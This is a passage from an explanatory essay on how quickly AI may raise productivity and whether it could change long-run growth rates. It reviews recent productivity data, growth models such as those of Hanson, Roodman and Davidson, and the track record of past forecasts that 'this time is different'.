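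It is hard to say how long the internet itself took to raise productivity. Productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, within a few years of the internet's commercial launch, but Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* attributes those gains to an information technology revolution decades in the making, so firms had already spent years learning to use computers when the internet arrived. The internet spread quickly over existing lines, but productivity growth slowed after about 2005, even as the share of people online kept rising toward 90 percent.

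An economist who uses electricity's history to estimate how long AI's economic effects will be delayed may well be too cautious. The argument gives less reason to revise an estimate based on computers and the internet, because that estimate already allows for at least some reuse of existing infrastructure.

### What AI still needs

Companies are in fact building a great deal of infrastructure for AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* summarizes a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share of the economy than the United States spent on past booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications.

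These sums are hard to reconcile with the idea that the infrastructure already exists, but they don't refute the argument. A few companies build data centers for everyone, much as utilities built power stations, so an ordinary firm can rent capacity instead of building it. When capacity is short, firms face higher prices and usage limits. Memory chips are already in short supply. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes fast memory as a binding constraint as models grow, and two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's supply of the main type of memory chip. Power could also become a constraint, since data centers need a lot of it and new plants and lines take years to build.

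The way a firm organizes its work is the closer parallel to the factory floor. Soto and colleagues distinguish the falling cost of running a model from the fixed cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which is often high and poorly measured. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) likewise stressed how much the gains depend on complementary investments.

Rules and responsibility also affect how fast AI spreads. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers predicted from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance and data privacy may be among the reasons. In jobs that involve care or safety, employers may worry about who is liable for a mistake. The Phoenix Center describes a survey of 100,000 Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which those who didn't use ChatGPT mostly cited employer restrictions and a need for training. Telling workers what AI could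 do changed their beliefs but hardly changed their behavior. Trust may also be slow to develop because a firm that can't tell when an AI system is wrong has to pay someone to check its work.

Offices should still be easier to reorganize than factories. A manager can try a new routine with one team for a month and drop it if it fails, and AI can write some of the software that connects it to older systems. But the PC didn't require companies to rebuild their workplaces either, and American productivity growth still took about fifteen years to speed up after its launch.

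Part of that wait reflects how few computers firms had at first. David and Wright cite figures showing that computers provided less than 2 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 18 percent in 1992. AI users can skip most of that slow buildup, so it seems reasonable to expect a shorter delay than the PC's, and a much shorter one than electricity's. But AI's threefold lead in workplace adoption doesn't mean that firms will reorganize three times as fast. If Messer counts from the release of ChatGPT, his dates run from late 2027 to late 2030. Those dates are possible, but he reaches them by arguing that each technology spreads faster than the last, and the evidence for that is mainly about first use. Baily, Byrne and colleagues accept that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, but still describe integrating such technologies as historically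 "a protracted process".

### Productivity data up to late 2026

American labor productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In February 2026, Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* reported the view that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Imas changed his mind that March after a large upward revision to the data, and now sees signs of gains from AI (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

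The timing doesn't fit this argument very well. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and persistent effects are likely, with most of the transition yet to come.

The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. CSIS reports that this measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. CSIS suspects that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their payrolls adjust. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had held on to the most workers. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted where hours growth slowed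 most or where productivity sped up. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent, whereas this time it has barely changed and hours have grown more slowly.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of AI up to 2024, when the industry data end. It is weaker evidence for 2025 and 2026. A single year's TFP growth is noisy, and statisticians may revise it heavily, as they did with the productivity figure for 1996.

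Comparisons between industries also give mixed results. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who compare the United States with Europe, find a link between AI adoption and productivity across industries but don't claim that AI is the cause. Soto and colleagues note that productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that this pattern has been fairly steady over time. The national accounts have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* reports evidence that AI raises productivity, but the evidence is weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

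Furman estimates AI's effect on spending separately from its effect on productivity. In November 2026 he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to 0.6 percent. Both estimates leave out productivity gains, and the same spending would have raised GDP by as much if the data centers had stood idle. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". In July he had guessed that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019.

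Bick and colleagues calculated that time savings of 1.4 percent of work hours could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. If productivity rises in proportion to time saved, the 2.1 percent of hours that workers reported saving in August 2026 would raise it by about 1.7 percent, more than three times Furman's guess. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or may not use it to produce more. Some of the gain may also be real but missing from the data because of the J-curve.

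A rough calculation suggests that the J-curve can't account for much unmeasured growth yet. For official figures to understate productivity growth by one percentage point every year, unmeasured investment would have to rise each year by about 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $340 billion. Messer puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30 billion to $40 billion. Even if every dollar came with ten dollars of uncounted reorganization, a generous assumption, the total would be only about 1 percent of GDP. If that investment built up over three years, the figures could be missing about a third of a point of growth a year, which would be a worthwhile gain but not a boom.

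This evidence is little help in predicting how fast AI's effects will grow. Furman expects labor productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The current data are compatible with his forecast, with slower growth and with much faster growth. In 1985, when the PC was about as old as ChatGPT is now, American productivity was growing by about 1.5 percent a year, and it continued at that rate for another decade before speeding up. An economist looking at the 1985 figures could have correctly concluded that computers had not yet had much effect, but could not have used those figures to tell whether computers ever would.

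## The argument that AI could change the long-run growth rate

Around 1400 the world economy grew by roughly 0.3 percent a year. Anyone who kept forecasting that rate would have been close to right for generations. By 1900 growth was about 3 percent a year, and no one could have predicted the increase from the accuracy of those earlier forecasts.

The fourth objection to the discount argument is that AI could end the current growth regime. A growth regime is a long period in which growth follows one stable pattern, such as the 2 percent a year per person that the United States has averaged since 1870. Past errors show how well forecasters predict the ups and downs within a regime, but not how likely the regime is to end or what would replace it. The productivity forecasts that economists have scored date from 1970 or later, so they all fall within one regime. If AI could end that regime,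 their errors would be a poor guide to the size of the change. The objection therefore depends on what caused earlier changes of regime and whether AI could cause another.

### Three readings of the record

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, might occur before 2100. Much depends on how far back one looks. If the steady 2 percent growth of the last 150 years is the guide, growth will stay near that rate or slow down.

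The past 10,000 years give a very different impression.

| Period | Growth in world output, % a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of years before 1400 | 0.03 | 2,300 years |
| Around 1400 | 0.3 | 230 years |
| Around 1900 | 3 | 23 years |
| If the pattern continued | 30 | 2.6 years |

Annual economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If this acceleration continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades.

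Davidson's third reading is ignorance. Someone who doesn't know why growth rose in the past, or why it then held steady, should give some weight to both patterns, with more on the recent one for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long-run one for distant dates. This is hard to fault, but it doesn't help much with a forecast for the next decade, because it is compatible with both a 1 percent and a 40 percent chance of explosive growth.

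Most economists seem to hold the first view. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the experts saw growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and received no information about advanced AI, so the survey probably measured how they extend the recent trend.

A common objection is that 30 percent annual growth is far outside anything ever observed. Davidson replies that 0.3 percent and 3 percent were also unprecedented when they first occurred. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls 30 percent impossible, but a less convincing reason to expect it, because the tenfold steps are ratios of very small and badly measured numbers. The growth rate has never risen by more than about 3 percentage points.

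### Hanson's growth modes

In 2008, Hanson defended a forecast of an economy that doubles within weeks. The forecast came from a statistical model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which treats economic history as a few growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. These are the estimates from his preferred version of the model, as revised in 2000.

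| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because the model puts the world in the middle of a long, slow shift from farming to industry. It predicted that the two modes would contribute equally by 2020, which implies growth of about 5.7 percent a year, on the way to more than 11 percent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of about 3.7 percent a year, so the preferred version's forecast was poor for the first two decades after its publication.

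A simpler version of the model, which just adds the modes together, predicted twentieth-century growth more accurately. It puts the doubling time of industry at 15 years. When Hanson fitted it to data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. But the simpler version's forecast for the next mode is much less precise, with a doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

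The forecast of a doubling time of weeks therefore comes from the version with the worse record. In his 2008 article, which Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every 3 to 13 weeks. His range of a week to a month requires a starting doubling time of about six years, which the world economy has never reached.

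### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a smooth curve to the same kind of history. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth rises as the economy gets bigger. If B is 0, growth is steady. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

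Each doubling then takes only about two thirds as long as the one before. If growth starts at 3.5 percent a year, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the next three take 11, 8 and 5. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 52 years. In general,

years until output is infinite = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, 28 years after his last data point. By this formula, that date would require growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Davidson makes the same criticism and offers an adjusted model that starts from the actual growth rate and delays explosive growth by about 40 years.

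The date also depends on the data.

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output over a million years, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output over a million years, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, from another economist's series that ends in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
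| Income per person, simulated from 10,000 BCE | before 6600 BCE |

Output can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out must start to matter before these dates. Roodman suggests three candidates. Investment and invention take time, which the equation ignores. People would change how much they save as the economy sped up. And production needs energy and materials, which are finite. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, simulated output shoots upward and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. His model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, but that figure holds only if the model is right, which he doesn't believe.

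In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an older version of the curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They evidently meant the date as a joke, according to Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked. On that day the world had a little over 8 billion people. The curve left out falling birth rates. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 by the late 2010s.

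### More people, more ideas

Falling birth rates are also the main explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Any number of workshops can use the same idea at once, so doubling the number of people and tools roughly doubles output even without new ideas, and any new ideas raise it further.

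This loop broke in about 1880. As families in rich countries grew richer, they had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. If AI systems did the work of people, they could restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more AI systems. Davidson therefore partly rejects the charge that he is claiming AI makes this time different, and writes that in one sense "this time will be the same".

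The strength of the loop can be estimated with a simple sum. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth accelerates if

β + r > 1

where β is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more of every input that output can buy, and r is the percentage rise in ideas that 1 percent more research eventually brings. They take r to be 0.32, from the study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The next table applies that value to all three periods, with Roodman's illustrative figures for the first.

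| Period | What extra output can buy | β | β + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Tools, people and skills, but not land | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Since about 1880 | Machines | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| If AI can do all human work | Machines and AI workers | 1.0 | 1.32 |

Counting education as something output can buy would raise the middle figure to about 0.9, still short of 1. If land kept a one-tenth share in the last row, the sum would be 1.22, the same as before 1880. So growth could accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find. But the last row assumes that AI and robots do every essential task, which proponents of the weak-links argument dispute.

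The historical evidence for this loop is suggestive but thin. Davidson cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that had no contact with each other for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Ranking the regions by how advanced their technology was in 1500 gives the same order as ranking them by their initial population. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120. But the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not have been the cause.

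American history fits less well, because population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Defenders can answer that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Research can't keep outgrowing the population forever, and Davidson expects growth to slow as the population levels off unless AI takes over research. On his account, then, steady 2 percent growth isn't a safe assumption either. Most growth models produce a constant rate only if one of their parameters has exactly the right value, and economists have struggled to explain why it would.

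### How much two transitions can show

Most figures for the distant past are informed guesses. Roodman uses error margins of 25 percent either way for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. To turn population into output, he assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year, bare subsistence, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. The early part of the series therefore mostly reflects population.

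Hanson's hunting mode depends on just two estimates of prehistoric population, and Roodman found an apparent error in one of them. Hanson uses a figure of half a million people in 750,000 BCE, but the assumptions in the original source imply almost 10 million.

It isn't even clear that growth accelerated before the industrial revolution. Davidson finds some evidence that it did, but notes that Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion in a longer analysis, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Roodman replied in a comment on the post that growth accelerates as long as B is above 0. That is true of his equation, but a single jump from slow to fast growth would also produce a positive estimate of B. His results give some support to a single jump, since output rose faster than his curve predicts between 1820 and 1913 and more slowly after 1960. Cold Takes' *A note on historical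 economic growth* calls the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

On another reading of the historical record, growth has changed regime several times without exploding. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A two-point annual rise is 2 percent growth when TFP is 100, but 1 percent when it is 200. Growth rates would therefore drift down between rare, moderate increases in the annual amount. A forecaster who accepted this reading could expect AI to bring another such increase without expecting growth anywhere near 30 percent.

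Even if farming and industry were both true changes of regime, that makes only two in 10,000 years, or a 2 percent chance per century. But Hanson counts in doublings of output, and by that measure the next change is overdue, since industry has already produced more doublings than hunting or farming did. If industry had lasted for only as many doublings as one of those earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, depending on which is used. There is some reason to prefer doublings, since a new way of growing may only become possible once the economy reaches a certain size. Two cases are too few, however, to show which measure is right.

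The same problem affects how long a change would take. In Hanson's simpler model, the shift from farming to industry lasted from about 1730 to 1903. If a shift driven by AI took as long, ten-year forecasts based on recent trends would hold up well. But the farming economy took 860 years to double, so the shift lasted a fifth of one doubling time, and a fifth of the present doubling time is three or four years. The slower pace seems more plausible for anything that requires new laws, institutions or habits, because a larger economy doesn't make people change those faster. Software and factories might not have the same limit.

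Electricity and computing are often the first evidence people raise against the idea that AI could change the long-run growth rate. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) quotes a prediction that AI will raise American growth to 20 percent within ten years. It replies that electricity, consumer goods and modern transport created an entirely different world in the fifty years after 1870, yet its author knows of no extreme growth figures from that period.

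This is good evidence that a technology can transform daily life without changing the growth rate. The demographic explanation predicts this, because electric motors and computers made workers more productive but couldn't be used to produce more workers. That also means the explanation has never been tested in a modern economy. The fastest modern growth, sustained at up to about 10 percent a year in countries such as China, came largely from adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

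This objection relies on history even though it is about a break with the past. It uses the same method as the discount argument, but with a reference class of 10,000 years instead of 150. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu says that acceleration on this scale is perhaps "something of a historical norm". But if errors made in one growth regime are weak evidence about a move to another, then the move from farming to industry may also be weak evidence about the move from industry to AI.

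The longer reference class has its own record of errors. Von Foerster's date for population and Roodman's 2022 were too early, as was 2004, when a curve that Hanson fitted for comparison and rejected reached infinity. These dates were mostly offered as curiosities, so they don't count for much as failed forecasts. Still, anyone who discounts forecasts of technology booms for predicting them too early should also discount these curves, and Davidson's 40-year delay is an adjustment of that kind.

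### Double-digit growth within fifteen years

People in the AI industry often expect the change soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, advises people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a similar claim. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, and they accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth, but they doubt that the conditions for it will hold.

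They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the average growth rate that implies. They also point out that growth is unlikely to jump overnight, so it would have to exceed that average later. The last column below shows an invented case in which growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years.

| Income after 15 years, relative to today | Steady growth needed, % a year | Growth needed in the last ten years, % a year |
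|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 4.2 times | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 times | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| 51 times | 30.0 | 46.8 |

Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and the table shows that even this would roughly double incomes. The exercise is a good check on careless numbers, but it relies on a sense of what is plausible that people formed under the present growth regime. Someone in 1800 would probably have greatly underestimated how much richer the world would be in 2000.

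For double-digit growth, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting their spending to things that need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy a lot of economic value.
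5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 33 percent. They aren't independent, because AI that can automate research would also help to automate everything else, so the true figure would probably be higher. The assumptions also differ in importance. Cyberattacks that cost 5 percent of output every year would make the economy smaller, but after the first year would hardly change its growth rate unless they also discouraged investment. The fifth assumption may not be necessary, since an economy in which machines do all the work can grow very fast without new ideas.

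Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast. In their model, with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and an AI worker is a system that does as much work as one person. If s is 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000 as well, from chip prices at the time and a guess at the computing power of the human brain.

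The estimate is therefore almost exactly at the threshold. If matching a person took ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices would make the condition easier to meet. But the estimate covers only computing and electricity, and much human work would also require a robot.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found that many lack numerical estimates. The objection that land or energy will limit growth, for example, needs an estimate of how far the economy could expand before the limit took effect. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously, though they think stopping AI-driven growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries.

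Their complaint is fair, but some objections are quantified. Moll and Imas's second assumption is close to the weak-links argument, which implies a ceiling on output. If people kept only the tasks that make up 5 percent of costs, and output reached its ceiling within 15 years, growth would average about 9 percent a year with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and about 22 percent with a σ of 0.5. Whether this objection rules out double-digit growth therefore depends on σ.

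A few years of very fast growth wouldn't mean that the long-run growth rate had changed. In a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though it doesn't pass 30 percent a year until AI has automated close to 50 to 70 percent of them. Jones and Tonetti's formula also allows a short period of fast growth. At σ = 0.3, the 35 percent gain from unlimited productivity in half of all inputs would come to 16 percent a year if it arrived over two years, and then the boost would end. A forecaster who saw only those two years could easily mistake them for the start of explosive growth.

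Some of the disagreement is about dates. Moll and Imas leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of this century. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against much confidence in that estimate because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

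Davidson concluded in 2021 that the chance of explosive growth this century was more than 10 percent. He multiplied two estimates: a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time, and a more than one-third chance that it then leads to explosive growth. Five years of rapid progress in AI are a good reason to raise the first estimate but much weaker evidence about the second, which depends on bottlenecks in the rest of the economy.

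## How earlier claims that "this time is different" turned out

All four objections claim, in some form, that this time is different. People made similar claims about electricity, computers and the internet, and the best-known ones mostly turned out to be wrong. But people who expected the old pattern to continue have also made some very bad forecasts, so a fair comparison has to assess both groups' forecasts.

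### How to score a claim

Scoring a claim requires knowing who made it and when, what difference they alleged, what number and date they attached to it, and what happened. The number and date are often missing. Open Philanthropy studied long-range forecasting exercises from past decades and learned little, because the forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely included a level of confidence. Cold Takes describes a wide search for systematic evidence on futurists' track records that also found very little.

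Newer forecasts are easier to check, though still not easy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, though some of the others were not yet due (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

Scoring a forecast also requires a baseline, because a wrong forecast can still be more accurate than the alternative. An enthusiast who predicted in 1997 that productivity would grow 4 percent a year would have been too optimistic, but much closer to the outcome than CBO, which expected 1.2 percent.

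The table covers seven claims that something had changed and six forecasts or warnings that assumed it had not.

| Who and when | Type | Forecast | What happened | Was there a real difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Break | Human thought reaches its limit in 1921, or else about 2025 | No sign of it | Electricity was new, but the law behind the dates was arbitrary |
| Irving Fisher, 1929 | Break | Share prices stay high and soon rise further | They fell by almost 90% by 1932 | Yes, in factories |
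| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Break | Machines can do any human work by 1980 | They couldn't | Not at the time |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Break | Productivity growth speeds up, and private firms add few jobs | About 15 million new private jobs in ten years, and slower productivity growth after 1973 | Only the beginnings |
| Alan Greenspan, late 1990s | Break | Higher productivity growth lets the economy boom without high inflation | Largely correct until about 2004 | Yes |
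| John Chambers, 2000 | Break | US growth of 5% a year, and the internet as half of GDP by 2010 | Growth of about 1.8% a year to 2010, and an internet share of about 5% | Yes, but much smaller |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Break | AI does better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | It did on some narrow tasks, and the number of radiologists rose by about 10% | Partly |
| Thomas Malthus, 1798 | Continuity | Population growth keeps most people poor | Population and wages both rose strongly in the next century | Yes |
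| David Ricardo, 1817 | Continuity | Profits fall until growth stops | Growth continued | Yes |
| US automation commission, 1966 | Continuity | Productivity growth of about 3% a year may continue or increase | About 1.5% a year from 1974 | Yes, a slowdown |
| International Energy Agency, 2009 | Continuity | 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030 | The world passed that in 2016 | Yes |
| Kenneth Frazier of Merck, 2020 | Continuity | It is misleading to promise a Covid vaccine by the end of the year | Regulators authorized one in December | Yes |
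| Paid forecasters, 2021 | Continuity | The best AI scores 13% on a mathematics test by mid-2022 | It scored 50% | Yes |

### A law of acceleration and a new era

Henry Adams had earlier derived a law of accelerating progress from coal output, but he used a different calculation to date its climax. In a 1909 essay, later published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases, each lasting, in years, the square root of the length of the one before. The "mechanical" phase had begun in 1600 and lasted 300 years. The "electric" phase would therefore last about 17 and a half years, until 1917, and the "ethereal" phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

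Adams's fallback date was 2025. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead of 300, the next two phases would last about 20 and 4.5 years and end around then. Fisher and Severini, who treat Adams as a forerunner of people who expect a technological singularity, mention only 2025.

Adams's square-root law has no sound basis, because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so if Adams had counted in months, the electric phase would have lasted only five years and ended in 1905. He also left open whether the last phase would be followed by a long standstill, human control of cosmic forces, or something else, so he gave a date but predicted almost nothing that anyone could check.

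In the 1920s, many investors and economists believed in a "new era" in which research, mass production and better management had made the American economy permanently stronger. In October 1929 Irving Fisher, a leading economist at Yale, said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau" and that he expected them to be a good deal higher within months. The market crashed that month. By 1932 the Dow Jones index had fallen almost 90 percent from its 1929 peak, which it didn't regain until 1954.

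Yet Irving Fisher was right that industry had changed. Electrification was making factories more productive, and the economic historian Alexander Field has found that American productivity kept rising quickly during the Depression. Fisher's mistake was thinking that better factories would hold up share prices and prevent a slump. His failure is a good reason to distrust stock market forecasts but a poor reason to discount productivity forecasts.

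### The automation scare of the 1960s

The claim most like today's came in March 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The memorandum argued that computers and self-regulating machines had started a new era of production, as different from the industrial era as the industrial era was from the agricultural (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The new system of production would have "almost unlimited productive capacity" and need less and less human labor. Since people got most of their income from jobs, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

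The committee cited recent data. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, and the committee expected it to accelerate further. Unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more. The committee credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created from 1957 to 1962. It concluded that private firms would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers spread through service industries as many experts expected.

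Three years are too few to establish a trend, especially just after a recession, when productivity usually rises quickly. Under the updating rule that Edge and colleagues describe, three years of 3.5 percent growth would raise an estimate of trend growth from 3 percent to only about 3.15 percent.

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission agreed that productivity growth had risen from 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War to 3.2 percent from 1947 to 1965. But it found no "sharp break" in technical progress and thought one unlikely in the next decade.

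The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. When each worker produces more and the workforce is also growing, total spending has to grow fast enough to buy the extra output, or firms will need fewer workers. Between 1953 and 1960 spending grew slightly too slowly, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Tax cuts and other measures then raised demand, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen to 4.1 percent. The commission noted that in 1965 unemployment fell most among people with the least schooling, the group that automation should have hit hardest.

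To judge whether a break was coming, the commission looked at how long inventions took to affect the economy. Its studies suggested that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. Anything that would transform the economy within ten years should therefore already be visible as a product in development. This was a sensible test, and the computers of 1966 failed it. Today's AI meets part of the test because it is already on the market, so the commission's reasoning is a weaker argument against a break now than it was then.

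The employment forecast that government statisticians made for the commission was also fairly accurate. They projected that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, assuming only 3 percent unemployment. The actual figure was about 86 million, even though the country was in a deep recession that year.

### Machines that could do any work within twenty years

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do any work a man can do. The deadline was 1980, and the forecast was badly wrong. Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in one of Simon's books, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to an essay from 1960.

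Other AI pioneers also made predictions that were too early. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his estimate back 16 years, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

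Simon's famous sentence is the weakest part of his essay. In the same passage he said that what machines can do doesn't determine what people will do, because work would go to whichever had the comparative advantage, meaning whichever was relatively better at it. He expected people to keep jobs that involved rough terrain, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving and dealing with others face to face. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the essay's predictions about work and management "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's forecasts about AI. Langlois isn't a neutral judge, since he shares much of Simon's view of work, but the jobs Simon listed resemble those that economists still expect to be hard for machines.

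Simon also didn't expect an economic break. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued with Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum. Simon wrote that fifty years of rapid technical progress had not kept people from finding work, and that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He forecast that average incomes would double from $14,000 in 1986 to $28,000 in 2006, which takes growth of 3.5 percent a year. If he meant constant prices, as his argument seems to require, that was well above the long-run American average.

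He made two predictions that people often conflate, that machines would match human abilities within a generation and that the economy would carry on much as before. The first prediction failed, so the second was never tested, and his record can't show what human-level AI would do to the economy. It is strong evidence only that predicting when such AI will arrive is risky.

### Hinton and the radiologists

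Hinton's forecast is more recent, and AI did a good part of what he predicted. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though according to Inside Story he added that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that no one on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton's expertise covered the prediction but not the hospitals, insurers and regulators on which the advice depended.

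The prediction began to come true almost at once. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that researchers released a model in 2017 that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for only one condition in one type of image. Doing even a modest part of a radiologist's daily work takes dozens of them, and someone has to know which one to use.

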